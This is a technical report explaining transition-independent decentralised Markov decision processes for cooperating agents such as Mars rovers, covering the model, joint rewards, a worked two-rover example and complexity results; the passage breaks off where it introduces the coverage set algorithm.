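# Planning for cooperating agents with independent states: exact and approximate methods for transition-independent decentralised MDPs

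## The model: separate states, one shared reward

A transition-independent decentralised Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a team whose members work apart. While working, each agent (a robot, a program or any other decision-maker) sees and affects only its own part of the world. A single team reward links the agents, because it depends on what all of them do. Planning means choosing a rule of action for every agent before the work begins, to maximise the team's expected reward. *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2003) introduced the class for two agents. A longer paper, *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004), extended it to any number.

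The leading example was a group of rovers on Mars that are only occasionally in contact with ground control. At each contact, they send back their data and receive a new mission, which is a set of sites where they could take pictures or run experiments. Each rover then works on its own until the next contact. Its time, electricity and memory are limited, and the amount each site will use up is uncertain, so it may have to abandon part of the mission. Most sites lie in one rover's area, but a few lie on a border where two or more rovers can reach them. Ground control wants the most valuable collection of data overall. Having each rover maximise the value of its own data will not achieve this, because two readings of the same rock are worth little more than one.

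The second example in the 2004 paper is reconnaissance by unmanned aircraft in combat. The aircraft keep radio silence because transmitting would reveal their position. Each flies to several locations, collects information and returns. An aircraft that finds something interesting may stay there longer and skip a later stop.

The model here is for teams that cannot talk to one another, divide up work or replan together once they have set out. They can still plan together beforehand, with full knowledge of one another's tasks and of the probabilities involved. Many real teams do communicate while they work. *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) describes CADRE, a NASA mission with three small Moon rovers, planned as of September for launch in late 2026. The rovers are to elect a leader, divide the work among themselves and replan together if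 one rover's battery runs down.

### From one decision-maker to a team

The building block is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of one agent acting under uncertainty. It consists of a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R⟩:

- S is a finite set of states, one of which is the start state.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.

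The agent always sees the current state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) uses the finite-horizon version, in which the agent acts for a fixed number of steps T and tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards. A policy for this version assigns an action to each state at each time step. A lone rover that knows where it is, what it has collected and how much of the day remains faces this kind of problem.

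If the agent gets only partial or noisy information about the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. A policy must then take the agent's whole history of observations as input, since an old observation may still carry information about the current state.

A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) hands the process over to n agents at once. Its tuple is ⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O⟩:

- S is the set of states of the whole system.
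- A = A₁ × … × Aₙ is the set of joint actions, with Aᵢ the actions open to agent i.
- P(s′ | s, a₁ … aₙ) is the transition probability, which may depend on everybody's action.
- R(s, a₁ … aₙ, s′) is one reward, paid to the team.
- Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ is the set of joint observations, with Ωᵢ the observations agent i can make.
- O(o₁ … oₙ | s, a₁ … aₙ, s′) is the probability that the agents make these observations.

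Textbook versions, such as Amato's (2024) in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also list the set of agents, the horizon and a discount factor for later rewards. A local policy specifies one agent's actions based on its own history, and a joint policy is a set of local policies, one for each agent. The problem would be much simpler if every agent could see the full state, because a planner could then treat the team as one agent that takes joint actions, solve an ordinary MDP, and give each agent its part of the policy. This does not work in a Dec-POMDP because the agents do not see the full state that the policy depends on.

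A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations determine the state. Formally, P(s′ | o₁ … oₙ) = 1 whenever the observations o₁ … oₙ can occur on arrival in s′. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, illustrate this with two robots that try to meet on a grid. Each knows its own coordinates but cannot see the other. The two pairs of coordinates make up the whole state, so the problem is a Dec-MDP. If rough terrain that neither robot can sense also affects their movements, the problem is only a Dec-POMDP. The name "Dec-MDP" can mislead, since no single agent need see the whole state, and the agents cannot pool their observations while they work.

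### Splitting the state among the agents

General Dec-MDPs are extremely hard to solve. The class in this report's title gets its structure from a further set of assumptions, which Becker and colleagues state for a *factored* Dec-MDP, one whose state splits into n + 1 components:

S = S₀ × S₁ × … × Sₙ

The component Sᵢ holds agent i's features. S₀ holds outside features, such as the time, that may affect the agents but that no agent can change. No feature may belong to two components. An agent's local state, written ŝᵢ, combines its own component with the outside features. A rover's local state contains its position, the data it has collected and the time left in the day.

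**Transition independence** means that the probability of the next state breaks up in the same way:

P(s′₀ … s′ₙ | s₀ … sₙ, a₁ … aₙ) = P₀(s′₀ | s₀) · ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(s′ᵢ | ŝᵢ, aᵢ, s′₀)

The agents do not affect the outside features, and each agent's next state depends only on its own local state, its own action and those features. Rovers satisfy this assumption if several can work at one site without getting in each other's way. It fails in an example from Goldman and Zilberstein, in which two rovers push a movable obstacle from opposite sides, so each one's next position depends on the other's action. Whether the assumption holds can also depend on how coarse the planner's map is. In the reconnaissance example, each grid square represents a mile of airspace, so two aircraft can occupy the same square without interfering.

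**Observation independence** is the corresponding condition on what the agents see:

P(oᵢ | s, a₁ … aₙ, s′, the other agents' observations) = P(oᵢ | ŝᵢ, aᵢ, ŝ′ᵢ)

An agent's observation depends only on its own action and its own local state before and after that action. A rover that reads its position from its own instruments satisfies this condition. If the rovers carry flashlights, one rover's light may change what another can see, which would violate it. Becker and colleagues mention a subtler violation, in which a rover leaves a marker on a rock where another can find it. Even if the marker doesn't affect any rover's movements, it violates the condition because it works as a message, which the model doesn't allow.

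**Local full observability** means that each agent's observation identifies its local state: for every oᵢ there is a ŝᵢ with P(ŝᵢ | oᵢ) = 1. A rover, for example, must always know its own position. Becker and colleagues list this as a separate property, but Goldman and Zilberstein prove that in a Dec-MDP it follows from independent transitions and observations. The idea of the proof is that the other agents' observations add nothing to what agent i already knows about its own state, so if the pooled observations determine that state, agent i's own information must determine it too.

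Given these properties, the model no longer needs Ω and O, because each agent observes its local state directly. Goldman and Zilberstein also prove that an optimal local policy can map the agent's current local state and the time to an action, without using its history. This is a large part of why planning becomes easier (NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete).

**Reward independence** concerns the payoff. It requires local reward functions R₁ … Rₙ and a function f such that

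R(s, a₁ … aₙ, s′) = f(R₁(ŝ₁, a₁, ŝ′₁), …, Rₙ(ŝₙ, aₙ, ŝ′ₙ))

where raising any one local reward always raises f. The plain sum is the usual case. Rovers with no site in common satisfy the condition, because each can pursue its own total and the team's total will follow. Overlap destroys it. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*, treat a team of surveillance drones that move independently and earn one point for each distinct object in view. Two drones over the same object earn that point once, so neither drone can work out the worth of its position without knowing where the other is.

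A factored Dec-MDP with all of these properties is equivalent to n separate MDPs, which n planners could solve independently. If we drop only reward independence, the agents' transitions and observations remain independent, but the reward can no longer be separated by agent, so each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others. This report calls that class the *transition-independent Dec-MDP*.

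### Events and the joint reward

Becker and colleagues split the team's reward into two parts so that a planner can compute with it. The first part is the sum of the agents' local reward functions. The second is a list of extra rewards that depend on what several agents have accomplished, which requires a precise definition of accomplishment.

An agent's *history* is the sequence of its local states and actions, from the start state on. A *primitive event* is one step in a history, a triple (ŝ, a, ŝ′) of local state, action and next local state. An *event* is a set of primitive events, and it occurs if any of them appears in the history. One accomplishment usually takes many primitive events to describe. For example, "collect data at site 4" covers collecting there with six hours left and with eight hours left, which are different transitions because the local state includes the time.

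Becker and colleagues restrict the model to *proper* events. In a proper event, each primitive event can happen at most once in a history, and no two can happen in the same history. The rovers meet the first condition because the clock never repeats a time. The second requires that a rover cannot collect at the same site again. The modeller can ensure this with a state bit that records the collection or with a fixed order of visits.

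The *joint reward structure*, written ρ, is a list of constraints. Constraint k consists of a group Gₖ of at least two agents, one event Eₖⁱ for each agent i in the group, and a number cₖ, which is negative for a penalty. The team receives cₖ in addition to the local rewards if and only if every agent in the group brings about its event. "Constraint" is the standard term, although the agents do not have to satisfy it.

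Because each agent's process runs by itself, the planner can find the probability of an event from one agent's policy alone. For a primitive event e = (ŝ, a, ŝ′) and a policy πᵢ that chooses a in ŝ,

P(e | πᵢ) = Σₜ Pₜ(ŝ | πᵢ) · Pᵢ(ŝ′ | ŝ, a)

where Pₜ(ŝ | πᵢ) is the probability that the agent is in ŝ at step t. If the policy chooses some other action in ŝ, the probability is zero. For a whole event the planner adds up its members:

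P(E | πᵢ) = Σ P(e | πᵢ), over all e in E

These sums are probabilities because a proper event can occur at most once in a history. If an event could occur twice in one history, the sums would give its expected number of occurrences, which can exceed 1.

The *global value* of a joint policy is then

GV(π₁ … πₙ) = Σᵢ V(πᵢ) + Σₖ cₖ · ∏ᵢ P(Eₖⁱ | πᵢ), with i running over the agents in Gₖ

V(πᵢ) is the *local value*, the expected sum of agent i's local rewards from its start state. The goal is a joint policy that maximises GV.

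The product in this formula is valid only if the outside features do not make the agents' histories statistically dependent. Suppose the weather is fine with probability 0.5, both rovers see it, and each collects at a border site exactly when it is fine. The formula gives the chance that both collect as 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the true chance is 0.5 because both rovers act on the same weather. Becker and colleagues name weather among the possible outside features. Goldman and Zilberstein admit only outside features that stay fixed or change predictably, as time does, and leave random shared features as an open problem. The restriction to predictable features applies from here on.

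### Redundant and complementary work

The sign of cₖ indicates the kind of interaction between the agents. Becker and colleagues' 2003 paper gives an example of each. Two spectrometer readings of the same rock are redundant, so the team's total reward should be less than the sum of the two local rewards, and cₖ is negative. Pictures of the rock's two sides are complementary because together they may allow a three-dimensional model that neither could support alone, so cₖ is positive.

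The 2004 paper works this out for three rovers and seven sites, three of them on borders. Each rover receives the full local reward for a site when it collects there, and ρ corrects the total:

| Border site | Local reward per rover | Value to the team if two rovers collect | Correction c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 15 | +5 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | −4 |

At site 4 the second visit adds nothing, so the correction cancels one of the two local rewards. At site 5 the second visit is worth half the first.

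Corrections between pairs are not always enough. Suppose three rovers can reach a site where one set of data is worth r and further sets are worth nothing. A penalty of −r for each pair gives the correct total for two visitors. But three visitors form three pairs, so the total is 3r − 3r = 0 instead of r. A fourth constraint, among all three rovers, is needed to add r back. The definition therefore allows groups larger than two.

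Any team reward over the agents' states and actions can be written as such a list, but the list may be very long. Becker and colleagues compare it to the notation for sparse matrices, which saves space only when most entries are zero. The list is useful when the agents interact in few ways, like rovers with a handful of border sites.

The list goes beyond the usual Dec-POMDP reward, which depends only on the states and actions of a single step. If one rover collects at a border site in the morning and another collects there in the afternoon, the correction is due even though they never collect at the same step. *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (Petrik and Zilberstein, 2014) makes this explicit. For two agents, it writes the joint reward as a matrix with an entry for every pairing of one agent's local state and action with the other's, whether or not the two coincide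 in time. The reward may therefore depend on the agents' histories, as the events of Becker and colleagues had already implied. More recently, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) keeps the agents' transitions separate and defines the common reward over their whole trajectories.

### Counting, ordering and what they cost

Some accomplishments are not proper events as they stand. The remedy is to put more memory into the local state.

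Suppose a rover can photograph a crater from several points, and the team earns a bonus once the rover has taken at least one picture. We can add a bit to the rover's state that starts at 0 and flips to 1 at the first picture. The event is then taking a picture that flips the bit, which can happen only once. If the bonus requires x different pictures, the state needs x bits, one for each picture, and the event is the flip of the last remaining 0. If it requires x repetitions of the same measurement, a counter of about log₂ x bits is enough.

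Conditions on how many agents succeed are harder to express, because a constraint gives its reward only when all its events occur. Suppose the team earns a bonus if exactly two of three rovers reach their targets. The planner replaces this bonus with three constraints, one for each way in which two rovers can succeed while the third fails. Failure must then count as an event, which requires two more bits, one recording whether the rover has reached its target and the other whether it still can. The failure event occurs when the rover has not reached its target and no longer can.

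Each additional bit of memory can double the number of local states, so ten bits can multiply it by about a thousand. The increase is often smaller because, as Becker and colleagues point out, the bits are already part of the Dec-MDP in many problems. For example, a rover that must not collect twice at a site has to remember its collections anyway.

The joint reward can also express some ordering rules. Suppose the team earns c if rover 1 surveys a site before rover 2 drills there. If the local state includes time, the planner can write one constraint for each time step t, which gives the team c if rover 1 surveys at t and rover 2 drills after t. At most one of these constraints can apply, since rover 1 surveys only once. But a 15-step mission needs 15 constraints to express this one rule, and the coverage set algorithm, which Becker and colleagues designed for this form of reward, takes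 more computation as the number of constraints grows.

The order can change only the reward. If an early survey made the drilling faster, rover 2's next state would depend on what rover 1 had done, and the transitions would no longer be independent. Rover 2 could then infer from its own clock that the survey had happened.

### Two rovers and one shared site

A small example will serve to compare the methods in later sections. Two identical rovers each begin with a drive, which turns out fast or slow with probability 0.5, independently of the other. Only the rover itself learns which. It then chooses between two sites:

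- its private site, with a local reward of 5 in either case;
- a site that both rovers can reach, with a local reward of 4 after a fast drive and 0 after a slow one.

If both rovers visit the shared site, the team gains an additional c = 8, whatever their speeds.

In the model, a rover's local states are *start*, *fast*, *slow* and *end*. Its event consists of two primitive events, (fast, shared, end) and (slow, shared, end). The event is proper because a rover passes through only one of the two middle states, and only once. The joint reward structure has a single entry, ρ = [(E₁, E₂, 8)]. Transitions and observations are independent because neither rover affects the other's drive or sees the other. Rewards are not independent, because the joint reward of 8 depends on both rovers' events.

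With two choices in each of two states, a rover has four policies:

| Policy | Local value | Event probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always private | 5 | 0 |
| Shared only if fast | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Always shared | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 1 |
| Shared only if slow | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 | 0.5 |

The last policy is never worth using, because it reaches the shared site exactly as often as "shared only if fast" but earns 2 less on the way. Replacing it with "shared only if fast" raises the global value by 2, whatever the other rover does.

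For any pair of policies the global value is V(π₁) + V(π₂) + 8 · P(E₁ | π₁) · P(E₂ | π₂). If both rovers go to the shared site only when fast, for instance, it is 4.5 + 4.5 + 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 11. The remaining three policies give these values:

| | Always private | Shared only if fast | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always private** | 10 | 9.5 | 7 |
| **Shared only if fast** | 9.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
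| **Always shared** | 7 | 10.5 | 12 |

The team's optimal value is 12, reached when both rovers follow "always shared", the policy with the lowest local value of the four. Two planners working separately would each pick "always private", giving a team value of 10. If one rover changes its policy while the other stays private, the team's value falls to 9.5 or 7.

The value of coordination depends on c. When c is below 4, each rover does best to stay private. When c is between 4 and 6⅔, the best pair of policies is "shared only if fast" for both rovers, so each risks the trip only when it gives up little by going. When c is above 6⅔, both should always go.

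## Why independence makes planning easier, and by how much

Complexity theory measures how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the length of its description. It deals with yes-or-no questions, so the planning problem becomes whether, for a given Dec-MDP and number K, there is a joint policy with an expected reward of at least K. For the two rovers with the shared site, the answer is yes at K = 12 and no at K = 13. Finding the optimal policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

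Five classes of problem matter here.

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input.
- **NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, give the example of a travelling salesman with a limit on the length of the tour. A tour within the limit is the certificate.
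- **PSPACE** contains the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.
- **EXP** allows exponential time, up to 2 to the power of a polynomial in the input length.
- **NEXP** works like NP, except that the certificate and the check may both be exponentially long.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class has an efficient translation into it, called a reduction, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Planning is P-complete for one agent that sees the state (an MDP) and PSPACE-complete for one that sees it only partly (a POMDP). Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for a team of two or more agents is NEXP-complete, for both Dec-POMDPs and Dec-MDPs.

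These results assume a horizon T smaller than the number of states. Without a limit like this, thirty binary digits in the input could specify a horizon of a billion steps, and just writing out the plan would take time exponential in the input length.

### The general case: a tiling hidden in a policy

To prove that Dec-MDPs are NEXP-hard, Bernstein and colleagues translate a known NEXP-complete problem, TILING, into a Dec-MDP. The input to TILING is the side length n of a square board, a set of tile types, and two lists of the pairs of types that may lie side by side and one above the other. The question is whether tiles of these types can fill the board under these rules, with type 0 in the upper left corner. The input gives n in binary, so a solution can be exponentially longer than the input. For example, writing n = 1,024 takes eleven binary digits, but the board has more than a million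 squares to fill.

The reduction turns a policy into a tiling. Its simplest version, from the first paper by Bernstein and colleagues, produces a two-agent Dec-POMDP that runs as follows:

1. The process draws two squares of the board at random, one binary digit at a time. Agent 1 sees only the digits of the first square and agent 2 only those of the second. On the board of side 1,024 this takes 40 steps.
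2. Each agent names a tile type for its square.
3. The team receives 0 if the two answers are compatible and −1 if they are not. Two agents with the same square must name the same tile, agents with neighbouring squares must respect the lists, and the corner must have tile 0.

The expected reward is 0 only if the agents pass the test for every pair of squares the process might draw. Neither agent knows the other's square, so both must answer from the same complete, correct tiling. A joint policy worth at least 0 therefore exists exactly when a correct tiling exists.

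The construction must also stay small. A separate state for every pair of squares would require about 10¹² states on this board, and writing them out would take exponential time. Instead, the state records a few facts, such as whether the digits of the two squares have matched so far, which a small automaton can update after each digit. The agents' histories contain all the other information. Each history of 20 digits identifies one square, and a policy must specify an answer for each of the million histories.

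This version is not a Dec-MDP, because neither agent can observe how the two squares are related. The first paper added a third agent that sees the whole state but can do nothing, which proved the result for Dec-MDPs with three or more agents. The later journal paper proved it for two. With only two agents, at least one of them has to observe any information stored in the state, and an agent that learned that the squares were neighbours could adjust its answer. In the new construction, the agents therefore give their tiles first and then repeat the digits of their squares, from which the process computes how the squares are related. To deter false reports, the state retains one digit of each agent's square, and repeating that digit wrongly brings a penalty. Each agent sees all the digits of its own square but does not know which one will be checked, so repeating any digit wrongly risks a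 penalty and pushes the expected reward below 0.

Goldman and Zilberstein report that even approximating the optimal joint policy for a general Dec-MDP remains at the level of NEXP. This follows from work by Rabinovich and colleagues. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) modelled teams as multi-prover interactive protocols, in which a verifier questions several provers who cannot talk to one another, and found complexity bounds that approximation cannot lower. The tiling construction uses the same kind of questioning.

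### Why the current local state is enough

The tiling construction works because the agents' histories contain far more information than the state, and the reward depends on that extra information. In a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, an agent gains nothing by remembering more than its current local state and the time. The argument, given here for two agents, has three steps.

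The first step is local full observability, which follows from the independence assumptions. The pooled observations determine the new state with probability 1, and independence splits that probability into two factors:

1 = P(s′₁, s′₂ | s₁, a₁, o₁, s₂, a₂, o₂) = P(s′₁ | s₁, a₁, o₁) · P(s′₂ | s₂, a₂, o₂)

Two probabilities can multiply to 1 only if both are 1. An agent that knows its previous local state and action can therefore determine its new local state from its own observation. Since it also knows its initial local state, it knows its local state at every step.

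Next, fix the policy of agent 2 and ask what agent 1 can learn about it along the way. Write h₁ and h₂ for the two agents' histories up to some step. The probability of the pair is a product of transition probabilities, and each factor belongs to one agent only. If we collect each agent's factors, we get P(h₁, h₂) = P(h₁) · P(h₂), and so

P(h₂ | h₁) = P(h₂)

Agent 1 can work out before the mission how likely agent 2 is to be in each state at each step, and nothing it sees later will change those probabilities. A rover that has had a slow drive still puts its partner's chance of a fast one at 0.5. The equation requires a known start state, or start states drawn independently. If the rovers' random start states were correlated, a rover would learn something about its partner from its first observation, and might have a reason to remember that observation.

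Finally, agent 1 can average over everything agent 2 might be doing. Its expected reward for action a₁ in local state s₁ at step t is

r̄ₜ(s₁, a₁) = Σ P(h₂) · R(s₁, s₂, a₁, π₂(h₂)), over all histories h₂ of agent 2 up to step t

where s₂ is the last state in h₂. Agent 1 now has an ordinary MDP with rewards that vary over time, and an optimal policy for such an MDP needs only the current state and the time. Time matters because a rover with one step left may have to choose differently from a rover in the same place with ten.

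Suppose rover 2 goes to the shared site only after a fast drive. It will be there with probability 0.5, so the joint reward of 8 adds an average of 4 to the value of rover 1's visit. If rover 1 has a fast drive, the shared site is worth 4 + 4 = 8 to the team, against 5 for the private site. If it has a slow drive, the shared site is worth 0 + 4 = 4, so rover 1 should choose the private site. The calculation also works for joint rewards that link events at different times. The planner multiplies cₖ by the probability of the other agent's event and adds the result to the reward for the transition that completes agent 1's event.

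Goldman and Zilberstein proved slightly less than this, because they assumed that agent 2's policy depends only on its current state. Their proof shows that agent 1 can ignore its history if agent 2 does too, but it doesn't rule out that two agents who both use their histories could do better than every pair that doesn't. In *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search*, Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012) gave an updated proof that holds whatever policies the teammates use. It works backwards from the last step and relies on P(h₂ | h₁) = P(h₂), which they justify informally for lack of space.

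The stronger statement lets us start with any optimal joint policy, even one that relies on memory, and replace agent 1's policy with one that uses only the local state and time, without lowering the team's expected reward. Doing the same for each remaining agent in turn gives an optimal joint policy in which no agent uses its history.

### How many policies remain

Suppose an agent has |A| actions, |Ω| observations and |S| local states. A policy based on histories needs an action for each possible sequence of observations. Goldman and Zilberstein put the number of such policies at |A|^(|Ω|^T), where the exponent counts only the longest histories. A policy based on the local state and the time needs only |S| · T actions, so there are |A|^(|S|T) such policies.

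With two actions, four local states and one observation for each state, the numbers are:

| Horizon T | Actions to specify, using histories | Policies, using histories | Actions to specify, using state and time | Policies, using state and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 20 | about 1 million |
| 10 | about 1 million | a number with 315,653 digits | 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² |
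| 20 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | a number with about 331 billion digits | 80 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Trying every policy is still infeasible at T = 20, even when the policies use only state and time. The important change is that each policy lists 80 actions instead of a trillion, so a planner can write one down and calculate its value.

The saving depends on the local state being much smaller than the history. A rover at site 4 with six hours left should act the same whether it lost time on its first drive or its second, as long as nothing else about the past affects its rewards or next moves. If something does, the local state must include it, as it does the bits and counters for events. The complexity results are stated in terms of the number of local states, so an algorithm that scales well with that number may still become slow as sites are added.

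### Guessing a policy and checking it

The problem is therefore in NP, because a joint policy can serve as the certificate. The policy consists of one table per agent, with |Sᵢ| · T actions. To check it, the planner works forward from each agent's start state and computes the probability of every local state at every step, which takes at most about |Sᵢ|² · T multiplications per agent. It then uses these probabilities to calculate the local values and event probabilities, puts them into the formula for the global value, and compares the result with K.

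For a general Dec-MDP, the same guess-and-check approach shows only that the problem is in NEXP, because the table has an entry for every history.

This argument depends on how the input describes the reward. If the reward is a list of constraints on events, the check works for any number of agents, since it handles each agent separately and then goes through the list once. If the reward is a table over joint states and actions, the argument is useful only for a small, fixed number of agents. Ten agents with 100 local states each have 10²⁰ joint states, so the check would be polynomial in the size of a table too large to write down. If the reward is a short formula over the states of many agents, the argument fails, because finding the expected reward could require summing over all the joint states. The horizon must also be at most polynomial in the size of the rest of the input, or the policy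 tables become too long.

### Why the problem is still hard

The proof of NP-hardness goes through a problem in which each agent acts only once. *Team decision problems*, as *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes them, are a static simplification of decentralised Markov decision problems. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis define a discrete version called DTEAM:

- Agent 1 observes a number k₁ and agent 2 a number k₂, each between 1 and N. All pairs are equally likely.
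- Each agent chooses one of M actions on the basis of its own number, so a decision rule is a function γᵢ from {1, …, N} to {1, …, M}.
- The team pays a cost c(k₁, k₂, γ₁(k₁), γ₂(k₂)).

The problem is to decide whether some pair of rules keeps the total cost over all N² pairs at or below a limit K. It is NP-complete even with K = 0, three actions per agent and costs of only 0 or 1.

DTEAM translates directly into a transition-independent Dec-MDP. Each agent begins in a start state, moves to one of N equally likely middle states, takes one of M actions there and ends. The transitions are independent because all pairs of numbers are equally likely. The joint reward structure contains one constraint for every combination of two numbers and two actions that has a cost, with that cost as the penalty, so there are at most N²M² constraints, the number of entries in the original cost table. A pair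 of rules with total cost at most K exists exactly when some joint policy has expected reward at least −K/N². An efficient planner for this class would therefore solve DTEAM efficiently, and with it every problem in NP. Together with the certificate argument, this gives Goldman and Zilberstein's result that planning for Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and observations is NP-complete. Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, restate the result and show that the complexity returns to NEXP when the independence assumptions weaken even slightly.

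The two-rover example is a small DTEAM, with N = 2 (fast or slow) and M = 2 (private or shared). The cost in each case is the team's maximum reward, 16, minus the reward it receives. If both rovers always go to the shared site, the rewards for the four pairs of drives are 16, 12, 12 and 8, so the costs are 0, 4, 4 and 8. These add up to 16, the lowest total that any pair of policies can reach. There are only sixteen pairs of policies, so a planner can check them all quickly. If a drive had 30 possible outcomes instead of two, each rover would have about a billion policies and the team about 10¹⁸ pairs. The planner could avoid checking every pair by fixing a policy for rover 1 and quickly finding the best one for rover 2, but that would still leave about a billion policies for rover 1 to check.

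Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, show that minimising an expected cost is NP-hard even with two agents and two actions each. They also consider a problem in which each combination of observations has a list of acceptable pairs of actions, and the agents need rules that always produce an acceptable pair. With two agents and two actions each, this problem can be solved in polynomial time, because every requirement links just two yes-or-no choices. It becomes NP-complete if one agent has a third action or if a third agent joins.

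Tsitsiklis and Athans's proof for expected costs allows the agents' observations to be correlated. Transition independence rules out this correlation, but the result still holds because the planner can make all pairs of observations equally likely and multiply each cost by the original probability of its pair. This leaves the ranking of the decision rules unchanged and moves the correlation into the joint reward, where the model allows any dependence between the agents.

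Tsitsiklis and Athans trace the difficulty to pairs of rules that neither agent can improve alone. Finding such a pair is relatively easy, but no simple test shows whether it is the best for the team. The two rovers have three such pairs: both always stay private (worth 10), both share only if fast (worth 11), and both always share (worth 12). In each case, any change by one rover alone lowers the team's value. An early theorem by Roy Radner guarantees that such a pair is optimal for the team if all the random quantities are Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. The theorem relies on convexity, which discrete choices such as "private or shared" lack.

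The hardness of DTEAM also limits approximation when planners measure performance as a cost. A polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of ten of the minimum cost, for example, would have to return a cost of 0 whenever 0 is possible, and so would solve the NP-complete problem with K = 0. Unless P = NP, this rules out guarantees that bound the cost by a multiple of the minimum. It does not rule out guarantees of coming within a fixed amount of the optimum or achieving a fraction of the best reward.

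All of these results concern the worst case. Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledge that average performance may matter more in practice, but it is much harder to analyse.

### Goals that make planning fast

Some teams in this class can plan in polynomial time. Goldman and Zilberstein study *goal-oriented* Dec-MDPs, in which every action has a cost and the team earns a further reward only if it is in a goal state at time T. For example, two robots might have to meet at their lander. An agent that has reached its part of a goal can wait there at no cost. Costs are *uniform* if all actions other than waiting cost the same. A general goal-oriented Dec-MDP is still NEXP-complete, because adding a goal state to the end of the tiling construction leaves the proof intact.

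Goldman and Zilberstein find that the problem is P-complete when transitions and observations are independent, costs are uniform and there is a single goal. Each agent solves its own MDP and takes the policy that reaches its part of the goal in the fewest expected steps. No intermediate rewards give it a reason to go elsewhere, and abandoning the goal would not lower its costs because every action costs the same.

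The argument relies on the quickest policy also being the one most likely to arrive in time. This is true on a grid where each move succeeds with the same fixed probability and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, but it can fail when there is a risky short cut. Suppose T = 3, each step costs 1, and the joint reward for meeting is 20. A safe road takes two steps. A short cut takes one step with probability 0.9 but otherwise traps the robot, which then incurs the cost of all three steps. The short cut has the lower expected cost per robot, 1.2 against 2. If both robots take it, the team's value is −2.4 + 0.81 × 20 = 13.8, whereas if both take the safe road, it is −4 + 20 = 16. Minimising expected steps would therefore select the worse plan, so the polynomial result needs a further condition that excludes such cases.

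When there are several possible goals, such as a lander and a station, the algorithm finds both agents' best policies for each one and computes the value of the pair. It then keeps the pair with the highest value. Given the same condition on routes, this is optimal only if neither agent would ever gain by changing its goal on the way.

An agent can gain by switching targets even when it hears nothing from its partner. Suppose both robots set out for the lander and robot 1 drifts off course until it is close to the station. Robot 2 may have drifted there too, and if that is likely enough, robot 1 does better to head for the station.

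Goldman and Zilberstein give an exact condition for when this never happens. Let i be the goal whose pair of policies has the highest value, and JR(k) the reward for reaching goal k. From agent 1's current state, let αᵢ(k) be the probability that it ends up at its part of goal k while following the policy for goal i, and let Cᵢ be the (negative) expected cost of that policy. Let βᵢ(k) be the corresponding probability for agent 2, computed from its start state because agent 1 has had no news of it since. Then for every other goal j, and every state that agent 1 can reach on its way to i,

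Σₖ αᵢ(k) · βᵢ(k) · JR(k) + Cᵢ ≥ Σₖ αⱼ(k) · βᵢ(k) · JR(k) + Cⱼ

The same must hold with the agents' roles swapped. The left side is the value of carrying on and the right side is the value of switching. Both omit agent 2's own cost because it is the same either way. Uniform costs matter here too, because if some actions cost more than others, an agent may do better to waste time away from an expensive goal it will probably not reach.

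### What is certain and what depends on P ≠ NP

Theorists have proved some of the separations between these classes and only conjectured the rest. The following table shows how the separations affect whether a planner can find an optimal policy in polynomial time.

| Planning problem, finite horizon | Complexity | Polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, state visible (MDP) | P-complete | Yes |
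| One agent, state partly visible (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE |
| Team, transition-independent Dec-MDP | NP-complete | Only if P = NP |
| Team, general Dec-MDP | NEXP-complete | No |

The last row does not depend on a conjecture, because P is provably smaller than NEXP. Bernstein and colleagues show that the general problem needs more than exponential time if EXP ≠ NEXP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

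The gap between the two team problems also does not depend on any unproven assumption, because the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem shows that NP is strictly smaller than NEXP. A modeller may sometimes restore independence by adding features to the agents' local states, but no polynomial-time translation can therefore turn every general Dec-MDP into a transition-independent one.

Transition-independent Dec-MDPs are intractable only if P ≠ NP, since planners could otherwise solve them in polynomial time. If P = NP, EXP and NEXP would also be equal, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis note, but general Dec-MDPs would still need exponential time in the worst case.

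## The coverage set algorithm

A planner that fixes one rover's policy can quickly find the best one for the other, but there may be billions of policies to fix. The coverage set algorithm, which Becker and colleagues published for two agents in 2003, shortens the list to policies that could belong to an optimal plan. It was the first algorithm to find optimal plans for a non-trivial class of Dec-MDPs without trying every policy. It has three stages:

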